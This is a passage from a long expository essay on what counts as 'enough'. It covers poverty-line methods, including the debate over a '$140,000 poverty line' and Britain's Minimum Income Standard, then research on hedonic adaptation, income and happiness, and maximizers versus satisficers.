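The government made a version of her measure official in 1969 and has since adjusted it only for inflation, without revising the diet or the multiplier. For a family of four with two children, the line was $31,812 in 2024.

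The official measure compares this line with a family's cash income before tax (Bijou and Shrider, *Poverty in the United States*, 2026), so food stamps and tax credits can't lift anyone out of official poverty. A supplemental measure counts these benefits. It also subtracts taxes and work expenses and includes housing in its estimate of basic needs (Dalaker, *Poverty in the United States in 2024*, 2026). In 2025 the official rate was 10.2%, or 34.5 million people, and the supplemental rate was 13.1%, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Alabama Public Radio (*Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025*, 2026).

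In November 2025 Michael Green, an investment strategist, argued in a widely shared essay that the poverty line for a family of four should be about $140,000. Noahpinion's *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly* quotes his central argument that most families now spend only 5 to 7% of their budget on food at home, so updating the food share in Orshansky's method would raise the multiplier from 3 to 16.

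In the American Enterprise Institute's *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (2025), Scott Winship, who studies poverty there, checked Green's arithmetic. Green started from an official figure of $31,200. Dividing that by three gives a minimum food budget of $10,400, and dividing that budget by a food share gives a poverty line.

| Food share used | Resulting line for a family of four |
|---|---|
| One third (Orshansky's figure) | $31,200 |
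| 42.5% (all food, 1901) | $24,470 |
| 12.9% (all food, 2023) | $80,620 |
| 8% (close to the share for food at home, 2023) | $130,000 |
| 7% | $148,570 |

Orshansky had counted all food, including restaurant meals, so an update faithful to her method would give about $80,000. A multiplier of 16 would give $166,400, which isn't Green's figure either.

Winship mainly objects that Green's method stops making sense as people get richer. Engel's law holds that the share of income spent on food falls as income rises. After adjusting for inflation, the average American household spent about $10,000 a year on food in both 1960 and 2023, while median family income rose by nearly $55,000. Families spent a smaller share on food mainly because they could afford more of other things. Green's method would raise the poverty line in response to that gain, and would set the lowest line in the table for 1901,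 when the country was poorer.

Jeremy Horpedahl, another economist, objected in Economist Writing Every Day's *The Poverty Line is Not $140,000* that Green had treated average spending as the minimum. The objection applies to the second half of Green's case, where he added up the cost of childcare, housing, health care and other items for a family in suburban New Jersey. Average rent, for example, pays for some space and comfort that a family could do without. Horpedahl also noted that programmes such as Medicaid use the official line, or a multiple of it, to decide who qualifies, so a line of $140,000 could make two-thirds of Americans eligible.

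According to Horpedahl, Green later more or less agreed that $140,000 would be a poor national poverty line. Some of his defenders said he meant only that life had become too expensive. Winship rejected this in AEI's *The Real Math of Survival*, quoting passages in which Green plainly proposed a new threshold.

The economists are right about the multiplier. But Green also wrote that he was calculating "the price of participation" (quoted in NewsNation's *Is $140K the real poverty line?*), and Orshansky's formula can't be used to calculate that price. Doing so would require a list of what people need to take part in society, with a price for each item.

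### A budget that groups of the public agree on

Researchers at Loughborough University have drawn up such a list for Britain since 2008. Their Minimum Income Standard is the income a household needs to reach what members of the public consider the minimum acceptable standard of living. It covers food, clothes and shelter, as well as the opportunities and choices people need to participate in society.

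The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) describes how the standard is set. Researchers bring together six to eight people from different backgrounds but the same kind of household, such as parents or pensioners, and ask them to think about an invented person instead of themselves. The group imagines going through that person's home room by room and agrees on what should be there, how good it should be and how long it should last. A nutritionist checks the menus and an energy expert works out how much fuel is needed. Later groups check the list and settle disagreements, and the researchers then price everything at named shops.

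Groups write a new list every four years and review it after two. For the 2026 review, the researchers ran 13 groups in cities including Cardiff, Leeds and Edinburgh. An item stayed on the list unless a group had a clear reason to change it and reached consensus.

Some of the arguments were about where need ends. In Bristol, a man suggested that braiding hair was a luxury. A mother of mixed-heritage children replied that hers needed braids, though not extensions, and braiding stayed in the budget. In Norwich, a woman who had never seen *Stranger Things* said she felt left out when others talked about it, and the budget for single adults now includes £5.99 a month for a streaming service with adverts. The list also includes a week in a seaside caravan for families and a second-hand car for households with children, but no car for other households.

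| Household | Weekly budget, with rent and childcare | Yearly income needed before tax | Share of the standard reached on a low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | £483 | £31,500 | 73% |
| Pensioner couple | £613 | £33,400 | 87% |
| Lone parent, two children | £1,138 | £67,600 | 67% |
| Couple, two children | £1,310 | £77,400 | 80% |

The last column assumes that working-age adults work full-time on the legal minimum wage and that the pensioners receive the full State Pension. It compares what they have left after paying for housing and childcare with what the standard requires.

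A single adult's food at home costs £80 a week, about a sixth of the total. Orshansky's multiplier would give £239, roughly half of what the groups thought necessary. So Green was right to suspect that three times the food bill no longer covers participation, at least in Britain, but raising the multiplier was the wrong way to find out how much income participation requires.

The biggest change in 2026 was in housing. Earlier groups had assumed that pensioners and families would rent from a council or housing association, which is cheaper than renting privately. The new groups still considered such a home good enough, but no longer thought people could get one in a reasonable time. A father in Cardiff with a disabled son had been told to expect a wait of at least eight years. Budgeting for private rents instead added about £5,000 a year to the income a single pensioner needs to reach the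 same level of well-being.

The method partly answers the charge of arbitrariness, because each pound in the budget has a reason that people can dispute. It resembles Timmer's suggestion that people settle the threshold politically, although a vote can be binding and the decisions of about a hundred recruits are not. The recruits also didn't have to decide who would pay. They might have argued longer about the caravan holiday if they had needed to raise taxes for it.

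The standard also assumes people in reasonably good health, so a disabled person may have an income above it and still not have enough. It works better for identifying households with too little than for showing that the rest have enough.

### Needs instead of incomes

Money does little to help a family get sewerage in a town that has no sewers. For this reason the World Bank also publishes a multidimensional measure, which combines income or consumption with non-monetary indicators. Basic-needs theories go further and define the threshold by what people must have, whatever their income.

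Len Doyal and Ian Gough set out the best-known account of basic needs in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). They argued that people in every culture need physical health and autonomy, meaning the capacity to make choices and act on them. People who lack either suffer serious harm because they can't take a proper part in social life. Doyal and Gough listed what health and autonomy depend on everywhere, including nutritious food, clean water, adequate housing, basic education and a secure childhood. Societies can meet these needs in different ways, for example by growing rice or wheat for food.

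They set the threshold for each item at the smallest amount that secures the best level of health and autonomy. More food than this may be enjoyable, but it doesn't make a person healthier or better able to run her life. If the benefits level off like this, the threshold has a natural location, like the fifth unit of medicine in Frankfurt's example. That seems right for vitamins but is less convincing for education, where each further year may add a little more autonomy.

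In *Decent Living Standards* (2018), Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min translated needs into a list of physical requirements. The list includes enough floor space, a comfortable indoor temperature, clean cooking equipment, a refrigerator, sanitation, access to health care and schooling, and means of transport and communication. Some of these belong to a household, but a community has to provide others, such as clinics and roads.

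Other researchers have used the list to estimate how much energy a decent life requires. For each item, they divide the energy needed to make it by the number of years it lasts, then add the energy it uses each year. Suppose a refrigerator takes 1,500 kilowatt-hours to make, lasts 15 years and uses 250 kilowatt-hours a year. Its yearly total is 1,500 ÷ 15 + 250 = 350 kilowatt-hours, or 87.5 for each member of a family of four. Adding up the per-person totals for every item and multiplying by the number of people gives the energy required each year for everyone to have enough.

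Such estimates are generally far below what people in rich countries use now. They depend heavily on assumptions about how well insulated homes are and whether people travel by bus or car. But a sufficientarian can use them to assess whether everyone could reach the threshold at the same time, which an income line can't show.

### Absolute and relative lines

An absolute poverty line, such as the official American one, keeps the same purchasing power over time, apart from corrections to the data. A relative line moves with other people's incomes. The usual British line is 60% of the median household income, where the median is the income of the household in the middle of the distribution.

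Suppose the median income is £30,000, so a relative poverty line set at 60% of the median is £18,000, and a woman has £16,000. If a recession cuts the median to £25,000, the line falls to £15,000 and she is no longer poor, although she can buy no more than before. If everyone's income doubles instead, she has £32,000 but is still poor, because the line is now £36,000. An absolute line would avoid both results, but it would not reflect what her neighbours now expect her to own. Whether it should depends on how the standard of enough ought to change as societies grow richer.

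Winship favours absolute poverty lines and admits that their level is arbitrary. He cites work by Richard Burkhauser and colleagues, who counted taxes, benefits and health insurance as well as cash. Under one line, the share of Americans in poverty fell from 19.5% in 1963 to 1.6% in 2019. Under a higher line, it fell from 70% to 10.5%. Winship concludes that the choice of level hardly matters, because poverty fell greatly under both.

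The choice of poverty line hardly affects the trend. But if an agency had used these lines to decide who received food in 2019, the higher line would have made more than six times as many people eligible as the lower one.

The Minimum Income Standard is neither a fixed basket of goods nor a fraction of median income. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation doesn't present it as a poverty line, but notes that almost all households below 60% of median income also fall short of it. Many households above 60% do too. Nation.Cymru's *4m UK households in work not earning enough for decent life* (2026) reports that 4.2 million households with someone in work were below the standard in the year before the 2024 change of government.

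### What happens on either side of the line

A government that promises to reduce the number of people below a line may be tempted to help those closest to it, like the charity that counted heads and neglected Ada. A headcount can also miss how far below the line people are. In the United States, the official poverty rate fell in 2025 even though incomes in the bottom tenth of families changed little. In Britain, about a fifth of the population has been poor for almost two decades, but Rural Services Network's *UK Poverty* reports that many of these people are now much further below the line than poor people used to be. FaithAction's *Joseph Rowntree Foundation Report* (2026) puts the number in very deep poverty at about 6.8 million, the highest on record. These figures don't prove that officials steered help towards people near the line. Wages, rents and benefit cuts could have produced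 the same pattern, and Britain's overall poverty rate should have fallen if ministers had been moving people across the line.

In April 2026, the British government stopped limiting means-tested benefits to a family's first two children, as part of a strategy to lift around 550,000 children out of poverty. But it kept a separate cap on the total benefits that households without work can receive. Many of these households will reach the cap before they get anything for a third child. Couples without work who have two children already have only 28% of the Minimum Income Standard, so some of the families with the least will gain little or nothing. The cap is older than the strategy, and ministers may have had other reasons for keeping it. Still, a target that counts children lifted over the line gives them little reason to remove it.

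People just above a cut-off have a different problem. *The Optical Illusion of Prosperity* quotes Green's complaint that Americans must be "destitute enough to qualify for aid, or rich enough to ignore the cost". He exaggerated, but benefits that shrink as income rises can leave people with little of any extra money they earn. A British pensioner above the relevant threshold typically loses 65p of Housing Benefit and 20p of Council Tax Support for each extra pound of income, and so keeps 15p. To pay another £10 of rent, she would need about £67 more income.

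This helps explain why a pensioner couple on the full State Pension reaches 87% of the Minimum Income Standard while a single pensioner reaches 90%. The couple's income is high enough for their benefits to start shrinking. Lone parents fare worse. One with two children who goes from half-time to full-time work on the minimum wage rises only from 59% of the standard to 67%, because her benefits fall and she has to pay for more childcare. Full-time work at that wage pays £24,853 a year, and she would need 2.7 times as much to reach the standard.

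Governments can withdraw support more gradually, much as philosophers can let priority fade instead of ending it at the threshold, but this is expensive. Suppose a household below the line receives £6,000 a year. If the government stops the payment at the line, a household that earns one pound too much loses all of it. If it withdraws 85p for each extra pound, the payment ends about £7,100 above the line. If it withdraws only 20p, households keep most of each extra pound, but the payment continues until their income is £30,000 above the line, and much of the money goes to households that already had enough.

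## Whether the line of enough keeps moving

A benefactor can bring someone up to the line and find, a few years later, that she is below it again even though her circumstances are no worse. Suppose the neighbour rated her life at 5 out of 10 after her operation. With hot meals and company, her rating rose to 7. A year later it is back at 5, although the meals still come. At least three things could have happened:

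- Hedonic adaptation: she has got used to the meals, and they no longer lift her mood.
- Rising aspirations: she enjoys the meals as much as ever, but she now wants outings too and is dissatisfied without them.
- Rescaling: she feels as good as she did a year ago, but she has seen how pleasant a week can be and now keeps 7 for better weeks than hers.

The woman who brings the meals can't tell from the rating whether it reflects adaptation or rescaling. More meals won't help for long if it is adaptation, but the help is still working if it is rescaling.

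### Getting used to good and bad fortune

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people are on a "hedonic treadmill", always returning to roughly the same level of happiness. In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the study that made the idea famous. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents, and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

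The study is weaker evidence for the treadmill than its reputation suggests. With only 22 winners, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate gain in happiness, and the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group. The researchers also hadn't measured happiness beforehand. Clark, Diener and colleagues point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008) that outgoing people may be more likely to take up activities that cause spinal injuries, so the victims could have started out happier than average. Replication Index (2026), a site about psychology research methods, adds that adaptation theory can't explain couples who are still happy together after fifty years.

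A larger study of Swedish lottery players, by Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020), found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the gain was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

Panel studies avoid the problem of the missing starting point by questioning the same people every year. Clark and colleagues used twenty years of a West German survey, with over 130,000 yearly ratings of life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They compared each person's ratings across years, allowing for changes in income, health and other circumstances. The table gives some of their estimates of how far life satisfaction differed from its usual level.

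| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Marriage, men | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.20 | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Widowhood, men | −0.14 | −1.02 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Widowhood, women | −0.53 | −1.02 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

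The boost from marriage had disappeared by the third year. Losing a husband or wife was the worst of the six events studied, but most of the drop faded within two years. Men who stayed unemployed hardly recovered at all. Unemployed women may have recovered after about four years, although the last figure for them comes from only 33 answers.

The widows' recovery may look more complete than it was. Their satisfaction had already fallen by half a point in the year before the death, perhaps because many were nursing a dying husband, and Clark and colleagues included such years in the baseline for measuring recovery. According to other panel research summarized in *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*, recovery from widowhood takes about seven years and may never be complete. The marriage result also depends on the method. In an earlier version of their paper, Clark, Diener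 and colleagues (2006) used the same twenty years of data and concluded that adaptation to marriage was incomplete.

Disability is the most disputed case. Richard Lucas, one of Clark's co-authors, followed 679 people in one national survey for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in another survey for somewhat less time. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee applied a different statistical model to one of these surveys and found considerable adaptation. Ed Diener and colleagues sided with Lucas on severe disability in a review quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*

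These averages also hide a lot of variation between people. *Predicting wellbeing over one year using sociodemographic factors, personality, health behaviours, cognition* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which some people adapted to an event and others did not. A benefactor can expect most newlyweds to return to their old level of satisfaction, but she can't assume that a particular widow will.

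### Wanting more

The economist Bernard van Praag asked Belgians in 1971 what income they would call excellent, good, sufficient or bad. According to Clark and colleagues, people who had earned more in the past attached larger amounts to each word. Van Praag called this preference drift.

People can still reach what they consider enough despite preference drift. Suppose a man earns £20,000 and says he would need £25,000, and that each extra pound he earns raises the amount he calls sufficient by 60p. A rise of £5,000 doesn't satisfy him, because he now says £28,000. But each extra pound narrows the gap by 40p, so he will have what he considers enough after a rise of £5,000 ÷ 0.4 = £12,500, at an income of £32,500. He would never catch up if each extra pound raised the amount by a full pound. Van Praag and his colleagues later proposed setting a poverty line at the income where what people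 have equals what they call sufficient.

Alois Stutzer found in Swiss data that people aspired to higher incomes if they earned more or lived in a richer community. Among people with the same income, those with higher aspirations were less satisfied. Making a whole village richer may therefore raise what its residents consider enough by more than helping one household would.

The Minimum Income Standard shows how a shared standard changes. In 2008, when researchers first asked groups of the British public to draw up a minimum budget, the groups included a home computer with internet access only for families with school-age children. Groups extended it to other working-age households in 2010 and to pensioners in 2014. Parents added a car in 2012. By 2026, the budget for single adults also included a streaming service.

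Some of this reflects changed circumstances rather than people wanting more. In 2008 a pensioner could pay her bills and deal with her council by post or over a counter, but many offices have since closed their counters and moved online, so she now needs the internet to do the same things. The groups' switch from council rents to private rents in 2026 is a clearer case, since it reflected long waiting lists and not higher standards. The streaming service is closer to a rise in aspirations, though the desire to join in conversations is not new.

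### Answering on a different scale

*Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example of a patient who rates his chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone and afterwards rates the same chronic pain at 5. He has learned what a 10 can feel like, but his chronic pain hasn't changed, and he may not have got any more used to it.

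Fabian (2021) argues in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* that the same thing happens with life satisfaction. People who would say their lives are improving may still give the same number year after year, because they have changed what the numbers stand for. If so, some of the adaptation researchers find in panel surveys isn't real. Rescaling can also hide part of a loss. If a man who has been unemployed for three years has lowered his idea of a 7, his answer understates how much worse his life has become.

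Rescaling might help resolve the Easterlin paradox. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that incomes in the United States had risen a great deal while average happiness showed no clear upward trend, even though richer people within a country tend to be happier. Researchers usually explain this by adaptation or by social comparison, in which people judge their incomes against their neighbours'. But suppose that a typical American's life was worth 70 units in 1950 and the best life she could imagine was worth 100, so she rated her life 7 out of 10. If a typical life fifty years later is worth 84 units and the best imaginable one is worth 120, the rating is still 7, although life is 20% better.

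In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tried to correct for this with old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present lives and their lives some years earlier. Suppose people rated their lives at 6 on average in one survey and at 6 again five years later, but in the later survey rated their lives five years earlier at only 5. By their own account they had gained a point, which comparing the two averages would miss. Using a correction of this kind, Prati and Senik found that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. But the correction depends on memory, and people who like to think they have made progress may remember the past as worse than it was. The corrected figures would then exaggerate the gain.

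Many economists doubt there is a paradox to explain, because they find that satisfaction rises with national income. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) covers about 178,000 people from 33 European countries, surveyed in four rounds between 2006 and 2023. Respondents rated their life satisfaction and reported how often in the past week they had been happy, enjoyed life, felt sad or felt depressed. The frequency answers are probably harder to rescale than the life-satisfaction ratings, because "most of the time" has a fairly stable meaning.

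When a country's income per person was 10% higher than its own average, emotional well-being was about 0.09 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and life satisfaction about 0.12 points higher. At that rate, a country would have to roughly triple its income to gain one point of emotional well-being. In Denmark, Norway and Britain the relationship was close to zero or negative. Fors Connolly and colleagues don't claim that income caused the differences.

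Their results don't refute Easterlin, whose claim is about the long run. Four rounds over 17 years that included a financial crisis and a pandemic may mostly reflect people feeling worse in recessions and better in recoveries. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor followed ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 and found no significant link between growth and happiness. In their analysis, the generosity of the welfare state mattered more.

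### Whether happiness levels off with income

If happiness stopped rising at some income, a benefactor would have a natural place to stop giving money. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton seemed to find such an income in 2010, when they analysed over 450,000 answers to yes-or-no questions about Americans' feelings on the previous day and reported no improvement above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. He found that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain.

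In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the smartphone data to settle the disagreement. They concluded that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15–20% of people. It kept rising for everyone else, and rose faster above $100,000 for the happiest. Most people could easily answer Kahneman and Deaton's questions favourably, so the questions measured differences in misery but not in happiness. The three researchers suggest that some miseries, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression, may remain however much money a person has.

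The $100,000 figure is Kahneman and Deaton's old threshold with an allowance for inflation. Killingsworth and colleagues didn't estimate it from the new data. Two critics reanalysed the data without assuming that threshold and reached different results. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, found no strong evidence of levelling off, even among the unhappy. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the threshold from the data and found that happiness levels off for everyone, but at about $200,000.

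Both have little data on the highest incomes. The survey recorded incomes in 15 brackets, only three of them above $200,000, and Bennedsen calls for more research. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth added two samples of wealthy people and found them substantially happier than people on high incomes. One sample had only 49 members, and according to Xataka On's *To No One’s Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does*, he published the study himself without peer review. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, found that among more than four thousand millionaires, greater wealth was associated with greater happiness only above $8–10 million, and then only modestly.

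The size of the effect is more useful to a benefactor than the dispute over its shape. In the smartphone data, median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. All these studies compare different people, so they can't show that more money would make a particular person happier. If income does explain the whole difference, an extra $15,000 would do as much for someone on $15,000 as an extra $250,000 would for someone on $250,000. That is a strong reason to give to poorer people first, but it doesn't establish what income is enough. The plateaus that researchers have proposed are all far above any ordinary poverty line.

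### Choosing a line that stays put

Suppose a benefactor decides that people have enough when they rate their lives at 7. If the benefits of her gifts fade as quickly as the pleasure of getting married, she will have to keep finding new gifts to keep people at 7. She can do better by working on problems that people don't get used to. The yearly German estimates add up to a loss of about 1.3 points for a widow over her first three years, and about 3.6 points for a man over five years of unemployment. If the benefactor can find a job for him or companionship for her, but not both, the job may do more good, even though the widow is more unhappy today. Her grief still matters, because people who will recover in two years still suffer until then.

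If the benefactor instead asks people what they would call enough, she should expect the answer to rise as she helps them, though perhaps by less than their incomes do. But Frankfurt's standard of reasonable contentment would let her refuse some of the new requests.

A line based on health or on what people can do is steadier. Once the neighbour can walk to the shops, she can still do so after the novelty wears off and she starts wishing for a car. The goods she needs may still change. Amartya Sen, the economist who developed the idea of capabilities, argued that what people must be able to do can stay the same while the goods required vary between societies. Adam Smith made a similar observation in 1776, when he wrote that a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. A benefactor who wants to keep pensioners in touch with their banks and doctors now has to pay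 for broadband, even though her standard hasn't changed.

Rescaling can make a benefactor think she has failed, even though it doesn't move the line. She can guard against this by also asking people whether their lives are better than a year ago, and by checking things that don't depend on a scale, such as how far the neighbour can walk.

### Getting used to too little

Sen worries more about adaptation when it makes people content with very little. He cites a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows said the same, although they were among the most deprived people in that society. A benefactor who relied on these reports would have directed medical help to the widowers.

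How far theories of well-being disagree about these widows depends partly on why the widows answered as they did. If they felt as bad as the men but had a lower standard for calling themselves well, every theory implies that they needed the doctor too. If they had stopped minding their aches, a hedonist has to say the aches did them less harm. If they had given up wanting better health, a desire theorist faces a similar problem. An objective list theorist who counts health as good for people can say the widows had too little of it in either case.

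In the German results, the unemployed men were still unhappy after years without work, so people don't always get used to deprivation. Even when someone does report a good life, adaptation may not be the reason. Someone who has lived in a wheelchair for ten years and rates her life at 8 may have found new work, new friends and new ways of getting about, and a benefactor who dismissed her answer as mere adaptation would be ignoring real improvements in her life. It would be more sensible to ask what she can and can't do now, and offer help with what she can't. The widows near Calcutta may never have had a doctor to turn to, so their answers couldn't show whether they would have refused one.

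## Whether people who settle for good enough are more satisfied

A person's satisfaction can depend on how she chose as well as what she got. Suppose two graduates take identical jobs at the same firm. One accepted the first offer that paid enough and was near her family. The other applied to forty firms, took the best offer she received, and still wonders about the employers who never replied. Psychologists would call the first a satisficer and the second a maximizer, and many have argued that satisficers are happier.

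Simon thought that everyone satisfices, but these psychologists treat satisficing as a trait that some people have more of than others.

### The Maximization Scale

*Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced the Maximization Scale, 13 statements that people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). High scorers count as maximizers and low scorers as satisficers. One statement is "I never settle for second best". Others are about flicking between television channels, writing several drafts of a simple letter, and struggling to choose a video to rent.

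The researchers gave the questionnaire to 1,747 people, including students, health workers, passengers at a railway station and potential jurors. Maximizing had a correlation of −0.25 with happiness, 0.34 with depression and 0.52 with a tendency to regret decisions. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores don't rise or fall together. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.25 means that about 42% of people with above-average maximizing scores are happier than average, compared with 58% of people with below-average scores. The correlation with happiness ranged from −0.34 among 72 students at an American college to −0.10 among 401 students in Vancouver.

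Schwartz and colleagues thought regret explained part of this. A satisficer who has found something good enough can ignore any further options, but a maximizer is left with doubts unless she checks them all, which is often impossible. After the researchers controlled for people's tendency to regret, the link between maximizing and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. But they warned that regret is itself closely tied to happiness and depression, so it may not be a separate cause.

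They also suspected that maximizers judge their results against other people's, since it is hard to know whether a salary or a meal is the best possible without such a comparison. In one experiment, students solved anagrams beside another student who worked either faster or slower. Maximizers beside a faster student ended up in a worse mood, while satisficers' moods hardly changed. However, only 15 maximizers had a faster partner.

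A bargaining game gave mixed results. In each round, 84 students offered part of a sum of money to a simulated partner, who could accept or refuse. Maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers when the partner accepted. In one version the students also learned the smallest amount the partner would have accepted, which should have made a generous offer easy to regret. Maximizers were no more dissatisfied in that version, perhaps because they had protected themselves by offering less.

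### Better paid and less satisfied

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) tested whether maximizers feel worse but get better results. In November 2001, 548 job-seeking students from 11 American colleges and universities filled in a version of the Maximization Scale, and the researchers questioned them again in February and May. The table compares the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half.

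| Measure | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted offer (1–9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November (1–9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May (1–9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximizers' salaries were 20% higher, and part of the gap remained after the researchers allowed for sex, age, subject, grades and university rank. Maximizers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers, but they made more use of careers services, company rankings and comparisons with their peers, which accounted for some of the difference in pay. They also fantasized more about jobs they weren't pursuing, and were more likely to wish they had pursued more options.

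Higher pay doesn't prove that the maximizers found better jobs. Rankings and friends may have steered them towards well-paid work that suited them less, and Iyengar and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured working conditions or prospects. The salary analysis covered only a little over a hundred graduates. Because the researchers asked about offers, the study can't show how anyone felt after a year in the job. But the extra money probably wouldn't have made up for much unhappiness. In the smartphone study of income and happiness, 20% more income was associated with only about a third of a point more happiness on a scale of 100.

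The maximizers already felt worse in November, before they had any offers to regret. Iyengar and colleagues adjusted for this and found that graduates who fantasized about other jobs, or wished they had searched more widely, were still less satisfied. But they asked about both in the same survey, so a graduate might have wished for a wider search because her offer disappointed her.

### What the scale measures

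Critics argue that maximizers look unhappy because the Maximization Scale does not distinguish anxiety from ambition. Someone who struggles to choose a video gets a higher score whether she is anxious or ambitious. Nenkov and colleagues (2008) analysed answers from more than 5,000 people and found that the scale's statements fell into three groups, which were related to well-being in different ways.

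| Part of the scale | Example | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| High standards | Refusing to settle for second best | None with happiness or life satisfaction |
| Searching for alternatives | Checking other radio stations while enjoying a song | More regret and lower life satisfaction |
| Difficulty in deciding | Finding it hard to buy a present for a friend | More regret and depression, and lower life satisfaction |

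Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, wrote a new scale that focuses on wanting the best. It keeps three of the original statements and adds six, such as "I am a maximizer" and "I never settle". They gave both scales to the same students, and 191 provided usable answers.

| Correlation with | Original scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
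| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Searching before past decisions | 0.08 | 0.21 |

On the new scale, maximizers were as satisfied with their lives as anyone else, although they still regretted more. The last row shows that the new scale was better than the old one at identifying students who said they had searched thoroughly before choosing, for example, a college or a flat. This counters the suspicion that Diab and colleagues had simply replaced maximizing with something more pleasant. But the students were 19 on average and had made few large decisions. Weinhardt, Morse and colleagues (2012), in *An item response theory and factor analytic examination*, later found statistical weaknesses in both scales.

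*The Maximization Inventory* (Turner, Rim and colleagues 2012) leaves high standards out of its measure of maximizing. In *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures* (Rim, Turner and colleagues 2011), the same team had found that people with high standards tended to be happier and more optimistic, whereas searching for alternatives and difficulty in deciding were both associated with lower well-being. They concluded that high standards didn't belong with the other two. The inventory measures searching and difficulty separately and adds a third scale for satisficing, which earlier researchers had treated as merely a low score for maximizing.

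People who scored high on the satisficing scale were happier and more optimistic. This is weaker evidence for settling than it appears, because the scale includes statements such as "In life I try to make the most of whatever path I take", which a cheerful maximizer could agree with more readily than a gloomy satisficer. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, make a similar criticism and add that other statements seem to be about tolerating uncertainty. In the same inventory, people who found decisions difficult were less happy, but searching for alternatives was not linked to happiness.

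In their review of 11 rival measures, Cheek and Schwartz revised Schwartz's account of the original scale, which he had helped to create. They define a maximizer as someone who wants the best option and tries to find it by searching and comparing. They treat regret and difficulty in deciding as possible causes or effects of maximizing. A scale that counts difficulty as part of maximizing can't show whether maximizing makes decisions difficult.

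They recommend measuring the wish for the best with a seven-statement scale by Dalal and colleagues (2015), who removed two statements about searching from Diab's version. But they disagree with Dalal's view that maximizers differ from satisficers only in having high standards that they refuse to lower. Simon's house seller would be a satisficer with high standards if he held out for a very high price and took the first offer that met it. A maximizer would keep wondering whether someone might pay more.

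Scales that focus on wanting the best generally don't predict unhappiness or depression. Jia, Ma and Ma (2024) also argue in *The Adaptive Function of Maximizing Decision-Making Style* that the goal and the search strategy have different effects, and that a single total score hides the difference. So the original correlations give people little reason to lower their standards. They give people more reason to stop searching once they find an option that meets them, though the evidence against searching is inconsistent.

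### Pooled results and large menus

The largest meta-analysis of maximizing and well-being, *The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues 2022), combined 683 results from 108 papers and 47,245 people. Research had found that maximizers have lower well-being, and the meta-analysis examined when that gap narrows. The gap was smaller when people could concentrate on the process of choosing instead of the outcome. Simpler choices helped less consistently than expected. Pooling so many studies makes the average more reliable, but it may still partly reflect indecision because most research on maximizing has used the original scale.

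The gap may also depend on where people live. Roets, Schwartz and Guan (2012) compared adults in the United States, Western Europe and China. Maximizers had lower well-being in the two Western samples, where regret seemed to account for the difference. Chinese maximizers also felt more regret, but their well-being was no lower. The researchers suggested that maximizing does more harm in societies where people have abundant choice and see it as important.

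If too many options cause the trouble, offering fewer should help. Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) offered shoppers a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one. This effect is called choice overload.

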